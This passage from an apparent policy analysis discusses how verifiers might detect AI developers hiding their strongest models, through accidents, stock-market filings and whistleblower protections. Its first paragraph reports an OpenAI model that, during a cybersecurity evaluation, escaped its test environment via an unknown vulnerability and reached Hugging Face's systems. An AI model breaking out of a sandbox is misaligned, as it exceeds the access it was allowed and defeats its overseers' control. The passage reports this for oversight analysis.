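Accidents can also reveal a model. In 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios counts this among the incidents caused by unreleased models. OpenAI hadn't planned to demonstrate the model's ability that way, so a verifier may learn something from such an incident that the firm would have preferred to keep quiet. But verifiers can't rely on accidents, and a careful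 firm will have fewer of them.

### Company filings

Developers that sell shares to the public, as Anthropic now does, also have to describe their business and its risks to investors. If a developer states in a filing that its staff use more capable models than customers can get, the verifier has a dated statement that the developer would find hard to retract. The financial figures are less helpful because companies usually report research and computing costs as totals. Even a sharp rise wouldn't reveal whether the money paid for K8, for a declared model or for a failed experiment.

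Filings may help more by giving employees another way to report. AIWI notes that American insiders might qualify for the SEC's whistleblower protection if their information shows that a company materially misled its shareholders. If a listed developer told investors that customers always had its best model while its own researchers used K8, an employee might be able to report that as a false statement to investors, even if no rule required the developer to share K8. The employee's lawyer would have to show that the difference mattered to shareholders.

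A developer that wants to hide its most capable model can leave it out of its filings, since no rule requires it to list its models there. It can also hold back the model's best results, credit them to a weaker model, or let its researchers publish them as their own work. If no sign of a hidden model appears in public, the verifier still can't tell whether one exists, because an honest developer without one would leave no sign either.
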